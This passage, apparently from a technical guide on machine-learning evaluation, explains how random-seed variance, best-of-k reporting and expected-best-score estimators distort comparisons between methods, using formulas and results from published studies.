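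### A method compared with itself

Reruns of real systems leave some doubt because nobody knows for certain which method is better. In 2018, Reimers and Gurevych avoided this problem by comparing a method with itself, so the right answer was always "no difference".

Researchers used one network design for seven tasks, such as marking names in English or German and finding words that describe events. For each task they trained 100,000 networks with the same code, settings and computer, changing only the random numbers. They randomly labelled half of the networks "method A" and the other half "method Ã", then paired the networks and ran the bootstrap test on each pair. A test suited to comparing methods would find a significant difference in about 5 per cent of pairs. The bootstrap test found one in 10.7 to 34.5 per cent, depending on the task.

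| Task | Pairs with a "significant" difference | Typical gap that just reaches significance | Gap that 5% of pairs exceed | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events (ACE 2005) | 34.5% | 1.97 | 4.32 | 9.04 |
| English names (CoNLL 2003) | 31.0% | 0.42 | 0.83 | 1.69 |
| Events (TempEval 3) | 10.7% | 1.19 | 1.48 | 2.99 |

(Gaps are in F1 points.)

A short calculation explains these rates. Let σ be the standard deviation, from seed to seed, of a trained model's score on an unlimited supply of text. Let s be the standard deviation that the luck of the test items adds to the gap between two models. The gap between two runs of the same method then has variance 2σ² + s². The bootstrap estimates only s, so it flags any gap above about 1.96s. If the gaps are normally distributed, the false positive rate is

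2Φ(−1.96 / √(1 + 2σ²/s²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. When σ is zero, this gives the intended 5 per cent. When σ equals s, it gives 26 per cent.

The formula can be checked against the table. The third column is roughly 1.96s and the fourth roughly 1.96√(2σ² + s²), so dividing the fourth by the third gives the square root in the formula. The predicted rates for the three tasks are 37, 32 and 12 per cent, close to those Reimers and Gurevych counted.

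The formula also implies that a larger test set makes the problem worse. Adding items reduces s but doesn't change σ, so a larger share of the accidental differences between seeds becomes significant. TempEval 3 has the lowest false positive rate of the three partly because a gap has to reach about 1.2 points before the bootstrap flags it, compared with 0.42 on the English names.

### Small shifts and failed runs in current language models

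Modern language models are far larger than Reimers and Gurevych's networks, and fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, which might be expected to make runs more alike. In recent measurements, some methods hardly vary between runs, some shift by a point or so, and some usually work but occasionally fail.

Researchers use "seed" for two things, which makes error bars easy to misread. *Projected Distillation* (2026) distinguishes the training seed, which changes the model's weights, from the evaluation seed, which only changes the answers sampled from fixed weights. In that study, the training seed caused about fifty times as much variation as the evaluation seed. An error bar over evaluation seeds therefore can't support a claim about a method.

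Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks trying to explain why fine-tuning did not improve their Greek model's accuracy, and they built five more training collections to fix it. Late in the project, they ran the three-seed check described earlier, which gave a range of 7.7 points. Every accuracy effect they had measured fell within that range, so they abandoned five conclusions they had already written down. They put the variation between training runs at roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually quote. The ratio is nearer 2.5 if both are expressed as standard deviations (4.4 points against about 1.7).

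One accuracy effect did hold up, a 6.9-point difference between two training recipes. It was smaller than the gap between seeds, but it came from 15 separately trained models instead of one run of each recipe.

The three Greek runs don't look like ordinary scatter, since two scored almost the same and the third far lower. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that the recipe may have an occasional failure mode, and other studies have seen the same thing:

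- *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) pretrained one small model with eight seeds and an ordinary recipe. Five runs reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5.
- van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Scores were largely consistent, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden spikes in their loss and finished well below the rest.
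- *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) fine-tuned several models with three seeds each, and one run diverged.

A team that trains once and gets a poor score can't tell whether the method is bad or the run failed. Van der Wal and colleagues could distinguish their two outlier runs from the others by statistics of the weights long before the test scores fell. But they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final result reliably, so predicting it this way would save little computing time.

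Ordinary run-to-run variation also matters when methods have similar scores. The Nepali study compared its models across test items and across seeds. Its main measure, chrF++, scores generated text by the letter and word sequences it shares with a reference text. The item-level test found several reliable differences in chrF++, including a small advantage for an eight-billion-parameter model over a three-billion-parameter one, but the seed-level intervals confirmed none of them. According to the study, a gap of about one point between single runs is not interpretable.

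The seed can decide whether a method appears to help. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested ways for a language model to improve by training on its own answers. One method, based on majority votes among the model's attempts, changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points with three seeds. With only the first seed, it would have appeared to be an improvement. STaR, which keeps only reasoning that led to a correct answer, raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points with every seed.

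The variation between seeds on one benchmark is a poor guide to the variation on another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports training three-billion-parameter models on an artificial language of nested brackets before showing them real text. Across three seeds, this raised the average score on a group of tasks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. In the same runs, the effect on BLiMP, a test of English grammar, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

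Fine-tuning scores also vary from run to run. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models with five seeds on two standard collections of language tasks and reported the variance of accuracy for each task. The three largest variances correspond to standard deviations of 4.3, 3.6 and 3.5 points.

Larger models may vary less. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write code, with three seeds per setting. The share of problems solved at the first attempt had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models and at most 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter models. Even so, two of the larger model's settings averaged 61.7 and 61.6 per cent, so a single run of each could have put either ahead.

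### The case that seed variance is harmless

All of this assumes that a higher-scoring run produced a better model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2024) argues that this is mostly false for standard training, where the runs produce almost equally good models and their scores differ because the test set is finite.

Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times with different random seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 10,000 test images. The average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, and some runs passed 95. Jordan then split the test images into two halves and found that runs that did well on the first half did not also do well on the second. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

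Two equally good networks can get different scores because they fail on different images. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2 per cent of the networks and another by 60.7 per cent. If the two outcomes were unrelated, 22.0 per cent of the networks would get both right, and 21.8 per cent did. When nearly all pairs of images behave like this, a run's score is like the result of 10,000 separate coin tosses, each with its own bias pᵢ. The variance of that score is (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for n images, and any variance beyond this must come from real differences between networks. Jordan therefore estimates the real variance as

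(n / (n − 1)) × [observed variance − (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)].

For the fully trained classifier, the standard deviation of test scores was 0.149 points and the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.033.

This makes the fifth step of the argument valid for models of this kind. The bootstrap already accounts for two equally good models failing on different items, so when σ is close to zero, its false positive rate is close to 5 per cent. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language model from 2018, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. The last column of this table gives the results of the formula above for Jordan's figures.

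| Training | Standard deviation of test scores | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy | Predicted false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 | 6% |
| Image classifier, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 | about 45% |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 | 6% |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 | about 47% |

The figure for BERT-large is rough because failed runs make its scores far from normally distributed. Still, a significance test on a single run is nearly as reliable as its significance level implies for BERT-base, but would mislead about half the time for BERT-large.

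Jordan's argument fits some of the evidence on language models. Van der Wal and colleagues found that runs with similar accuracy often gave different answers to individual questions. Agreement between runs was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, as one would expect from equally good models that fail on different items.

The error rate from a single run also gives a rough minimum for the spread of doc2vec's film-review scores. For tasks with two classes, Jordan derives a variance of about (error rate)/(2n) between equally good models, where n is the number of test examples. The derivation assumes that when, for example, 70 per cent of runs choose an answer, that answer is right about 70 per cent of the time, which holds approximately for neural networks. With an error of 10.3 per cent on 25,000 reviews, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.14 points. If doc2vec's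 classifiers meet the assumption, the 0.1-point gap between the best two models in the gensim notebook is smaller than the standard deviation between equally good models.

But the argument does not apply to Reimers and Gurevych's networks. If their runs had been equally good, the bootstrap would have flagged about 5 per cent of pairs, but it flagged up to 34.5 per cent. The argument also does not apply to the weak Greek run, which often failed to answer in the required form.

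Scoring runs on a very large test set can show whether they differ in quality, because the choice of test examples then has almost no effect on the scores. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) fine-tuned text models on small training sets and scored them on 600,000 reviews. Scores still differed between runs, so the runs differed in quality. To rank the networks reliably, the study averaged the scores of 1,000 trained models for each network. With 3,000 training examples, an experiment that trained each network once matched that ranking in only 24 per cent of 50 repetitions. The runs differed in their training examples as well as their seeds, so this figure overstates the effect of the seed alone.

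In another exception, Jordan found that the variance in true accuracy was at least six times as large when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images. Language models are regularly tested this way, since developers train them on general text and then test them on science questions or competition mathematics. Jordan did not test this case, so the size of the effect for language models is unknown.

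Even if all runs are equally good, the argument applies only to comparisons that use a significance test, which requires both models' answers to every item. Researchers who copy a rival's score from an earlier paper often have only that score, so their comparison doesn't account for the chance effect of which items are in the test set.

### How large a gap one run can support

If a method's scores have standard deviation d across runs, the gap between two of its runs has standard deviation √2 × d, and 95 per cent of such gaps are smaller than about 2.8d. A single run of each method is therefore good evidence of a difference between them only when the gap is clearly larger than that.

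*MLToolBench* (2026), a study of AI agents that do machine learning work, compared its own training method, SPICE, with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards only the final outcome. It trained a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds for each method. The ordinary method succeeded on 48.0, 46.8 and 48.8 per cent of tasks, a standard deviation of 1.0 points. SPICE scored 20.8 points higher on average, far more than the variation between those runs. Comparing a single run of each method would have given the right answer in all nine possible pairings. The runs all started from the same fine-tuned model, so results might vary more if the fine-tuning were repeated too.

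The Greek fine-tuning runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4, would need a gap of about 12 points. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds, which would require a gap of 14 points. It estimates that reliably detecting a 2-point gain, the size of many published results, would take about 99 seeds per method, and says almost nobody runs that many.

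The choice of benchmark also matters. Heineman and colleagues compared models that differed only in their pretraining text and measured how often the ranking of small models held for one-billion-parameter models. Rankings held more often on benchmarks where the spread between models was large compared with the noise between checkpoints (a correlation of 0.79). Neither the spread nor the noise alone predicted how often rankings held.

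Researchers rarely know d for large models because they rarely repeat the runs. According to *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), large-scale pretraining comparisons seldom use separate seeds, and two other 2026 studies of models with one to eight billion parameters used a single run per method. The paper used three seeds for most of its own pretraining runs, at sizes up to 3.1 billion parameters. One variant of its constraint, which groups weights in blocks of 32, did worse than the baseline with every seed at all three training budgets. With blocks of 8, whether the variant did better or worse than the baseline depended on the seed at two of the three budgets.

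## The best of k runs

Teams with the resources for several runs usually train their method k times and report the best run. They calculate this best-of-k score in two ways. Some score all k models on the test set and report the highest result. Others choose the model that does best on the development set and report its test score, whether or not it is the highest of the k. The two procedures give very different scores, though both are called best-of-k.

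### How the best score grows with k

Let F(x) be the probability that one run scores x or less. The best of k runs scores x or less only if every run does, and because the runs are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(best of k ≤ x) = F(x)ᵏ.

If a single run beats a score x one time in twenty, then F(x) = 0.95. The best of ten runs beats x with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, and the best of fifty runs beats it about 92 per cent of the time.

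Differentiating F(x)ᵏ gives the probability density of the best score, k f(x) F(x)ᵏ⁻¹, where f is the density for a single run. The expected best score is the integral of x times this density. If the scores are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation d, the integral simplifies to

expected best of k = m + cₖ × d,

where cₖ is the expected highest of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, derive this formula and give the constants for 5 and 10 runs. The others below come from evaluating the integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022).

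| Runs (k) | cₖ | Expected lead of the best run over the mean, if d = 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

Suppose two teams train the same method, whose test scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across runs, and each team reports its highest score. If one team makes 3 runs and the other makes 50, the team with 50 runs will report a score 0.7 points higher on average. That difference is larger than Ma and Hovy's published lead of 0.27 points over Lample and colleagues.

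The constant grows more slowly as k rises, and doubling its ten-run value takes more than 500 runs. But even a small k can change a ranking. In the invented example, method A had the higher mean (89.2 against 88.9) and method B had the wider spread. For the best of ten runs, the formula gives expected scores of 89.5 for A and 90.3 for B, close to the 89.5 and 90.4 in the example's table. B's expected best is already higher when each team makes two runs.

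Averaging the best few runs also inflates a score, but by less than reporting only the best one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) noted that papers in its field often reported the top few of several trials. If a team makes ten runs and averages the best five, the result is on average 0.74 standard deviations above the true mean, even though it looks like a proper average.

### What survives from the development set to the test set

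A careful team chooses its run before it looks at any test score. The chosen run then leads on the development set by about cₖ standard deviations. How much of that lead survives on the test set depends on the correlation ρ between the runs' development scores and their test scores. If both are normally distributed, a run that is z standard deviations above the mean on the development set is on average ρ × z standard deviations above it on the test set. Putting cₖ in place of z gives

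expected test score of the chosen run = m + ρ × d × cₖ.

For method B, with d = 0.91 and ten runs, the gain over the mean is 1.40 points if ρ is 1 and 0.28 points if ρ is 0.2. Choosing on the test set means ρ = 1, because the team reports the same score it used to choose the run. If ρ is 0.2 for both methods, A stays ahead of B, by 89.26 to 89.18. B leads only when ρ is above about 0.27. Two teams could therefore compare the same two methods with the same number of runs and reach opposite conclusions, only because one of them chose on the test set.

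The correlation is low when runs differ mostly by luck. As in the previous section, let σ be the standard deviation of the runs' true quality. A development score is true quality plus the luck of the development items, and a test score is true quality plus the luck of the test items. If the two kinds of luck are unrelated, all the correlation comes from true quality, so ρ = σ² / (d_dev × d), where d_dev is the standard deviation of the development scores. The gain from choosing is then

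cₖ × σ² / d_dev.

The formula no longer includes the test set. A larger development set reduces d_dev and improves the choice of run, but the gain can never exceed cₖ × σ.

Jordan's measurements of fine-tuned BERT models show how small the true gain from choosing the best run can be. For BERT-base, the standard deviation is 0.80 points for test scores and 0.21 for true accuracy. The best of ten runs would be about 0.08 points better than an average run, even if the development set used to choose it were as large as the test set. A team that chose on the test set would report a gain of 1.23 points, but its model would be no better than one chosen on that development set. BERT-large runs differ much more in quality, with standard deviations of 2.24 points for test scores and 2.08 for true accuracy. The formula gives a true gain of about 3 points, which is probably too high because failed runs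 make up much of the spread, but choosing the best run is still clearly worthwhile.

### Repeated training of two models

Bajgar and colleagues measured these quantities by training two models many times. They trained ResNet, a network that classifies images, 74 times on small photographs in 100 categories. They trained the AS Reader, which reads a passage from a children's book and fills in a missing noun, 370 times. They kept the settings fixed in these runs, so only the starting weights and the order of the data varied. They also trained the AS Reader 197 times with randomly drawn batch sizes and network sizes. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to their figures.

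| Model | Mean test accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Development–test correlation | Predicted gain, best of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, fixed settings | 68.41 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| AS Reader, fixed settings | 63.16 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| AS Reader, random settings | 61.26 | 2.48 | 0.83 | 2.4 |

Bajgar and colleagues found that, with fixed settings, choosing a run by its development-set score came close to picking at random. Choosing the best of five runs by test score instead would add 0.78 points for ResNet and 1.09 for the AS Reader. These gains are nearly as large as the typical step between successive published results on the same two benchmarks, which Bajgar and colleagues put at 0.86 and 1.15 points. Most papers on the children's book test reported only a best model and did not say how many runs it was chosen from.

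When settings were chosen at random, development scores were a good guide to test scores, because a network of a bad size does badly on both sets. Bajgar and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of runs from their pool and averaged the test score of the run with the highest development score. The average was 61.3 per cent for one run, 63.3 for five and 63.5 for twenty. The formula's prediction is close for five runs, at 63.7, but far too high for twenty, at 65.1. It assumes a symmetrical distribution, whereas these scores had a long tail below the mean and did not extend far above it. Once a team has avoided the bad settings, further runs add very little. The fixed settings averaged 63.2 per cent, so random search with twenty runs gained only 0.3 points over a typical run with sensible settings.

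### Two identical methods, each at its best

The low correlations affect comparisons between methods. In the second part of their experiment comparing a method with itself, Reimers and Gurevych split the 100,000 networks for each task into 1,000 groups of 50 for each label, "A" and "Ã". They took the network with the highest development score from each group and ran the bootstrap test on each of the 1,000 resulting pairs. Many papers and competitions work this way, with each side tuning in private and submitting its best model.

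| Task | False positives, single runs | False positives, best of 50 | Development–test correlation | Development gap that 5% of pairs exceed | Test gap that 5% of pairs exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events (ACE 2005) | 34.5% | 29.1% | 0.24 | 1.29 | 3.73 |
| German names (CoNLL 2003) | 33.2% | 25.7% | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.44 |
| English names (CoNLL 2003) | 31.0% | 21.7% | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Events (TempEval 3) | 10.7% | 9.4% | −0.02 | 0.74 | 1.41 |

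(Gaps are in F1 points.)

Choosing the best of 50 runs reduced false positives, but the bootstrap still found a difference in 9.4 to 29.1 per cent of pairs across the seven tasks, well above the intended 5 per cent. The formula for false positives in the previous section also applies here and predicts rates of 30, 29, 22 and 10 per cent for the four tasks.

The last two columns show the cause. On the English names, two chosen networks were nearly always within 0.27 points of each other on the development set, yet their test scores could easily differ by more than twice that. Reimers and Gurevych explain this with two runs that both score 78 per cent on the development set. One has a true accuracy of 80 per cent and scored 2 points low by chance, and the other has a true accuracy of 76 per cent and scored 2 points high. On the test set they score 81 and 75. If the rival's chosen run scores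 79, the outcome depends on which of the two runs the team happened to submit, and the team could not have told them apart by their development scores.

More runs do not solve the problem. On the English names, the false positive rate fell as the number of runs grew, but it levelled off after 40 or 50 and was still 21 per cent with 100 runs on each side. This is expected for normally distributed scores, because even with unlimited runs the chosen run's test score has a standard deviation of d × √(1 − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.23, that is 97 per cent of the original spread. The measured improvement was larger, with the test gap falling from 0.83 to 0.67, presumably because some runs were clearly bad on both sets and were never chosen. The remaining variation doesn't show up in the development scores, and only a larger development set can reduce it. Reimers and Gurevych recommend one about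 as large as the test set. They say researchers often make it much smaller to keep more data for training.

### Best-of-k with hundreds of candidates

Language models can now write and run machine-learning experiments, so one submission can be chosen from many candidates. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tests a system of language-model agents that compete in 30 past contests on Kaggle, a site that ranks entrants by how well their programs predict hidden data. The agents write programs for up to 72 hours, and the system submits the candidate that does best on held-out data. The candidates differ in design as well as seed, so they vary more in real quality than runs of one method do.

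Choosing submissions by their development scores still loses a lot of performance. Earlier work on a similar system found that choosing by test score instead would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points, so the pool contained good candidates that the development scores did not identify. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues let the agents draw their own development data and report their own scores, the average submission placed above 56.8 per cent of entrants after 24 hours and 56.3 per cent after 72, so the extra two days brought no improvement. When the system instead scored every candidate on the same hidden data, the average submission placed above 71.8 per cent after 24 hours and 76.0 per cent after 72. Choosing on the test set would still have given a result about 4 points higher.

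Faulty scores can explain why the first curve went flat. Some candidates had bugs in their evaluation code that gave them perfect development scores whatever the data, and the longer a search runs, the more likely one of these has the highest score. The formula for choosing on a development set can't explain the flattening, because under its assumptions more candidates never hurt and usually help. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found little sign that agents were fitting their programs too closely to the development data, which researchers had blamed for the decline. Test results kept improving even when they chose the winner on the same data that had guided the search.

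They also tried a plain best-of-k version, in which every attempt started from scratch. It scored 64.0 after 24 hours and 65.2 after 72, so tripling the time, and with it roughly tripling k, added 1.2 points. The version that built on earlier candidates kept improving over that time.

### Whether the best run is the one that matters

The main defence of best-of-k scores is that someone who needs a working model trains several, keeps the best and deletes the others, so an average over all the runs includes models that nobody uses. Bajgar and colleagues, who otherwise strongly criticize the practice, accept this argument for systems such as machine translation, where a company trains a model and then uses it for a long time.

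Reporting the best run clearly makes sense when a team releases the trained model itself. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a family of open language models. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the team ran one stage of fine-tuning with three seeds, which gave average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6 over a set of benchmarks, and kept the run with 72.6. The other two runs don't matter to someone who builds on that model. But someone who follows the same recipe with a new seed should expect about 71.5, the mean of the three. And if the team used the same benchmarks to choose the run and to score it, even someone who downloads the chosen model should expect slightly less than 72.6. The choice of run hardly matters for the 8-billion-parameter version, where five seeds gave scores between 59.8 and 60.1.

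The practical argument also requires the team to choose on data other than the test set, and to have enough of it. *ufakzeka-karar* (2026), which describes an open Turkish model that chooses among given options, used three seeds for every recipe and picked the seed and checkpoint on 255 customer-support questions kept apart from the test set. This is a legitimate way to pick the best of three runs, but on 255 questions a score near 90 per cent has a standard error of almost 2 points. That is precise enough to detect a failed run, but hardly enough to rank three good ones.

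*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives an idea of how much a company gains by choosing its best run to deploy. Researchers at Google trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest loss on the development data. The chosen seed's test loss was lower than the median seed's by 0.008 on average across designs, and by 0.003 for the median design. Switching from a simple design to the best one lowered the test loss from 0.064 to 0.025. The seed with the lowest test loss was often much better than the chosen one, so a table of the best test results would have described probes that the researchers had no way of picking. The test data deliberately came from different sources than the development data, which probably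 lowered the correlation between development loss and test loss.

The paper then compares designs in the way that matters for deployment, by estimating how often the best of 100 runs for one design, chosen on development data, would beat the best of 100 for another. It does this by resampling its 100 seeds per design. The strongest designs beat simple ones in every resample. The estimate was 0.51 for the chosen design against one found by an automated search, which is close to even. This is a fair use of best-of-k scores, because k is the same on both sides and the comparison accounts for the luck in each best run. It only helps readers who would train about as many runs themselves, although researchers can use the same pool to estimate the expected best for a smaller k. Bajgar and colleagues add that the average or median is a better guide when training is very expensive, or when a company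 has to train a new model for every customer.

A related defence is that failed runs don't count, because anyone would notice a failure and train again. This is right when the failures are obvious. Even a small development set would have exposed the weak Greek run, for instance, because so many of its answers lacked the required final line. In *Through the Looking Glass*, three of eight pretraining runs ended badly. If each run fails with probability 3/8, three runs will all fail only about 5 per cent of the time ((3/8)³), so a team that makes three runs and discards the failures will nearly always have a good model. But readers need to know that the method fails more than a third of the time, because using it safely takes three runs instead of one. Discarding failures also doesn't make comparisons of the remaining runs reliable, as the 21.7 per cent false positive rate on the English names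 shows.

### The seed as a setting to tune

The strongest argument for reporting the best run is that the seed is a hyperparameter, a setting that the researcher chooses, like the learning rate. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that researchers should therefore tune it the same way, by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on development data. Researchers don't average over good and bad learning rates when they compare methods. Leaderboards are meant to show which method can produce the best model, and on this view runs with untuned seeds are "suboptimal models" that don't belong in the comparison. Bethard classified 48 of 85 language processing papers as using seeds in a risky way. Half of the 48 used one fixed seed, and the other half compared methods by varying only the seed. Only 12 of the 85 used seeds to select a model, which Bethard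 considers safe.

There is some evidence that tuning the random seed improves results. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) fine-tuned BERT many times and found that the best run did far better than an average one, particularly on small datasets. On some tasks, the best run matched newer models that had been pretrained on more data. However, these were scores on the validation data, so part of the improvement came from picking the highest of many noisy scores.

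But seeds differ from learning rates. A learning rate that works well on one dataset will probably work on a similar one, and there is usually a reason why, while Bethard concedes that nobody can explain why one seed is better than another. For Bajgar and colleagues' reading model, development set scores predicted test scores well when the settings varied (0.83) but badly when only the random choices did (0.18). Training also amplifies tiny differences, as Summers and Dinneen's one-weight experiment showed, so a good seed is in effect a new draw on another machine or with slightly different data.

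A training run that does well on one test set may also do well on another, depending on the task. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) scored image classifiers on two test sets each, measuring certified robustness, the share of images for which a proof guarantees that tiny changes to the input won't change the answer. For handwritten digits, the correlation between scores on the two sets was never below 0.966, so seeds that did well on one set tended to do well on the other. For a dataset of frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.311. A team can check how well scores carry over before spending money on extra seeds, by scoring a few runs on two halves of its development data.

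For leaderboards, Bethard recommends tuning the seeds of both methods and then comparing the two best models by resampling the test set. Reimers and Gurevych had tested almost the same procedure and found differences between identical methods up to 29 per cent of the time. The two papers are compatible because Bethard's test compares two trained models, which is right for someone choosing which one to download. The test can mislead when a paper proposes a new architecture, because the paper is then making a claim about the method. Bethard also warns that varying only the seed covers a small part of the results a method can produce, and this applies to averages as much as to maxima.

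Bajgar and colleagues object to the idea of a "best possible model". If scores follow a normal distribution, there is no highest possible score, and even for accuracy, which stops at 100 per cent, the best possible run may be so rare that it has no practical meaning. A best score reported on its own also can't be refuted, because the claim is only that some run once reached that number, and worse replications don't contradict it, however many there are. If a team states k and how it chose the run, others can test the claim by training k models themselves and checking whether their best comes close.

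## The expected best of k runs

Best-of-k scores are hard to compare because teams use different values of k and few report them. Bajgar and colleagues proposed that every team report the expected best score for the same k. Each team trains a method m times, where m is at least k, and uses all m scores to estimate what the best of k runs would score on average. Teams with 50 and 10 runs can then both report the expected best of five. Bajgar and colleagues call this measure Boo_n, for "best out of n", where n is the k used here.

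### Weighting each run by its rank

Nobody knows a method's true score distribution, so the estimate uses the m observed scores in its place and treats each as equally likely. Sort the runs from worst to best. The best of k draws has rank j or lower with probability (j/m)ᵏ, for the same reason that the best of k runs scores x or less with probability F(x)ᵏ. It therefore has rank exactly j with probability (j/m)ᵏ − ((j − 1)/m)ᵏ, and this is the weight of run j:

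expected best of k ≈ Σ [ (j/m)ᵏ − ((j − 1)/m)ᵏ ] × xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the score of the run ranked j and the sum covers all m runs. When k is 1, every weight is 1/m and the result is the ordinary mean. As k grows, the weight moves towards the top runs.

The invented methods A and B have ten runs each. In the expected best score at k = 5, the best run has a weight of 0.41, the second 0.26, the third 0.16, and the five worst runs 0.03 in total. Method A leads by 0.3 points at k = 1, but B leads by 89.39 to 89.30 at k = 2 and by 89.90 to 89.40 at k = 5.

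This calculation selects runs by the same test scores it averages. Bajgar and colleagues instead rank the runs by development score and then take the weighted average of their test scores, which measures the expected result of choosing a run without seeing its test score. If B's 89.5 run had ranked first on the development set and its 90.4 run third, the two runs would swap weights, and B's expected best of five would drop to 89.67. If development scores were unrelated to test scores, the estimate would on average equal the plain mean, because selecting by development score would be no better than selecting at random. Runs with the same development score share their weights equally.

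Bajgar and colleagues resampled their pools of runs and found that the expected best of five varied far less than the test score of the single best run. For the reading model with random settings, it varied even less than the mean, because it gives almost no weight to that model's long tail of low scores.

### A curve over the tuning budget

An estimate for a single k is useful only to readers who plan that many runs. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) plot the estimate for every k from 1 to m and call the result expected validation performance. The curve uses the same weights but averages development scores. The runs usually come from random search, which draws each run's settings at random from ranges fixed in advance, and sometimes draws its seed too. The curve requires no extra training, because the search has already produced the m scores.

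Which of two methods has the higher expected best score can depend on the budget. Dodge and colleagues trained two classifiers 50 times each to sort sentences into five grades from very negative to very positive. Logistic regression, a simple model based on word counts, had the higher expected score for budgets up to about 10 trials, and a small neural network was better after that. They also compared three ways of giving a classifier its word vectors, with the budget measured in hours. With less than two hours, the simplest vectors were best. Between about six hours and a day, it was best to use vectors from a pretrained language model and leave them unchanged during training. With ten days, it was better to fine-tune that language model as well. An earlier paper had concluded that leaving the pretrained vectors unchanged was preferable, but in this experiment that was true only for the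 middle range of budgets.

Curves of the expected best score against the number of trials can also be used to estimate how much tuning went into a published score. One question-answering system needed 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor, for its expected best score to match the one in the original paper, which did not report this tuning. Of 50 language processing papers from a 2018 conference, 10 per cent gave the number of trials.

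When two methods have different tuning budgets, the comparison is reliable only if the one with the smaller budget wins, because more tuning would only widen its lead. If the other method wins, the reason could be the method itself or its larger budget.

Researchers still use these curves as a baseline for other tuning methods. *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters* (2025) compares a fixed list of five settings with the random-search curve for each task. On one image classification task, the list did as well as random search with three times the budget. On a translation task and an advertising dataset, it had no clear advantage over five random trials.

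### Drawing the same run twice

Tang, Lee and colleagues proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) that the rank-weighted estimate is too low on average whenever k is above 1 and the scores vary, because it draws runs with replacement. With ten runs and k equal to 5, about 70 per cent of the possible draws contain some run more than once. Those draws give the best of four or fewer distinct runs, while a team that trains five models gets the best of five.

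The remedy is to count only groups of k different runs. Ten runs contain 252 different groups of five. The run ranked j is the best of its group when the other k − 1 members all come from the j − 1 runs below it, so its weight is

C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Every such group is a genuine set of k independent runs. The average of their best scores is therefore neither too high nor too low in expectation, which statisticians call unbiased. (If every score is 0 or 1, the same weights give the usual estimate of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.)

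The two sets of weights give these estimates for the invented methods:

| k | A, with replacement | B, with replacement | A, without | B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.20 | 88.90 | 89.20 | 88.90 |
| 2 | 89.30 | 89.39 | 89.31 | 89.44 |
| 5 | 89.40 | 89.90 | 89.43 | 90.03 |
| 10 | 89.45 | 90.17 | 89.50 | 90.40 |

At k equal to 5, drawing with replacement lowers the estimate for B by 0.13 points and for A by only 0.03. The bias is larger for the method whose scores are more spread out, so it can favour the steadier method. Tang and colleagues found a case of this by fitting smooth distributions to the scores of 145 and 152 real training runs of two document classifiers, then simulating new runs for which they knew the true answer. One classifier, an LSTM (a network that reads text word by word), was harder to tune but better after enough trials. With 25 runs of each, the average estimate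 was wrongly higher for the simpler network at every k from 20 to 25.

The original formula for the estimate contains an error. According to Tang and colleagues, the 2019 text describes a calculation that uses only the first k scores, while the published code correctly uses all m.

### Why the unbiased estimate can choose the wrong method

In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied that an estimate's error comes from variance as well as bias. Variance measures how much the estimate would change if the team collected a new set of m runs. Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, is the variance plus the square of the bias.

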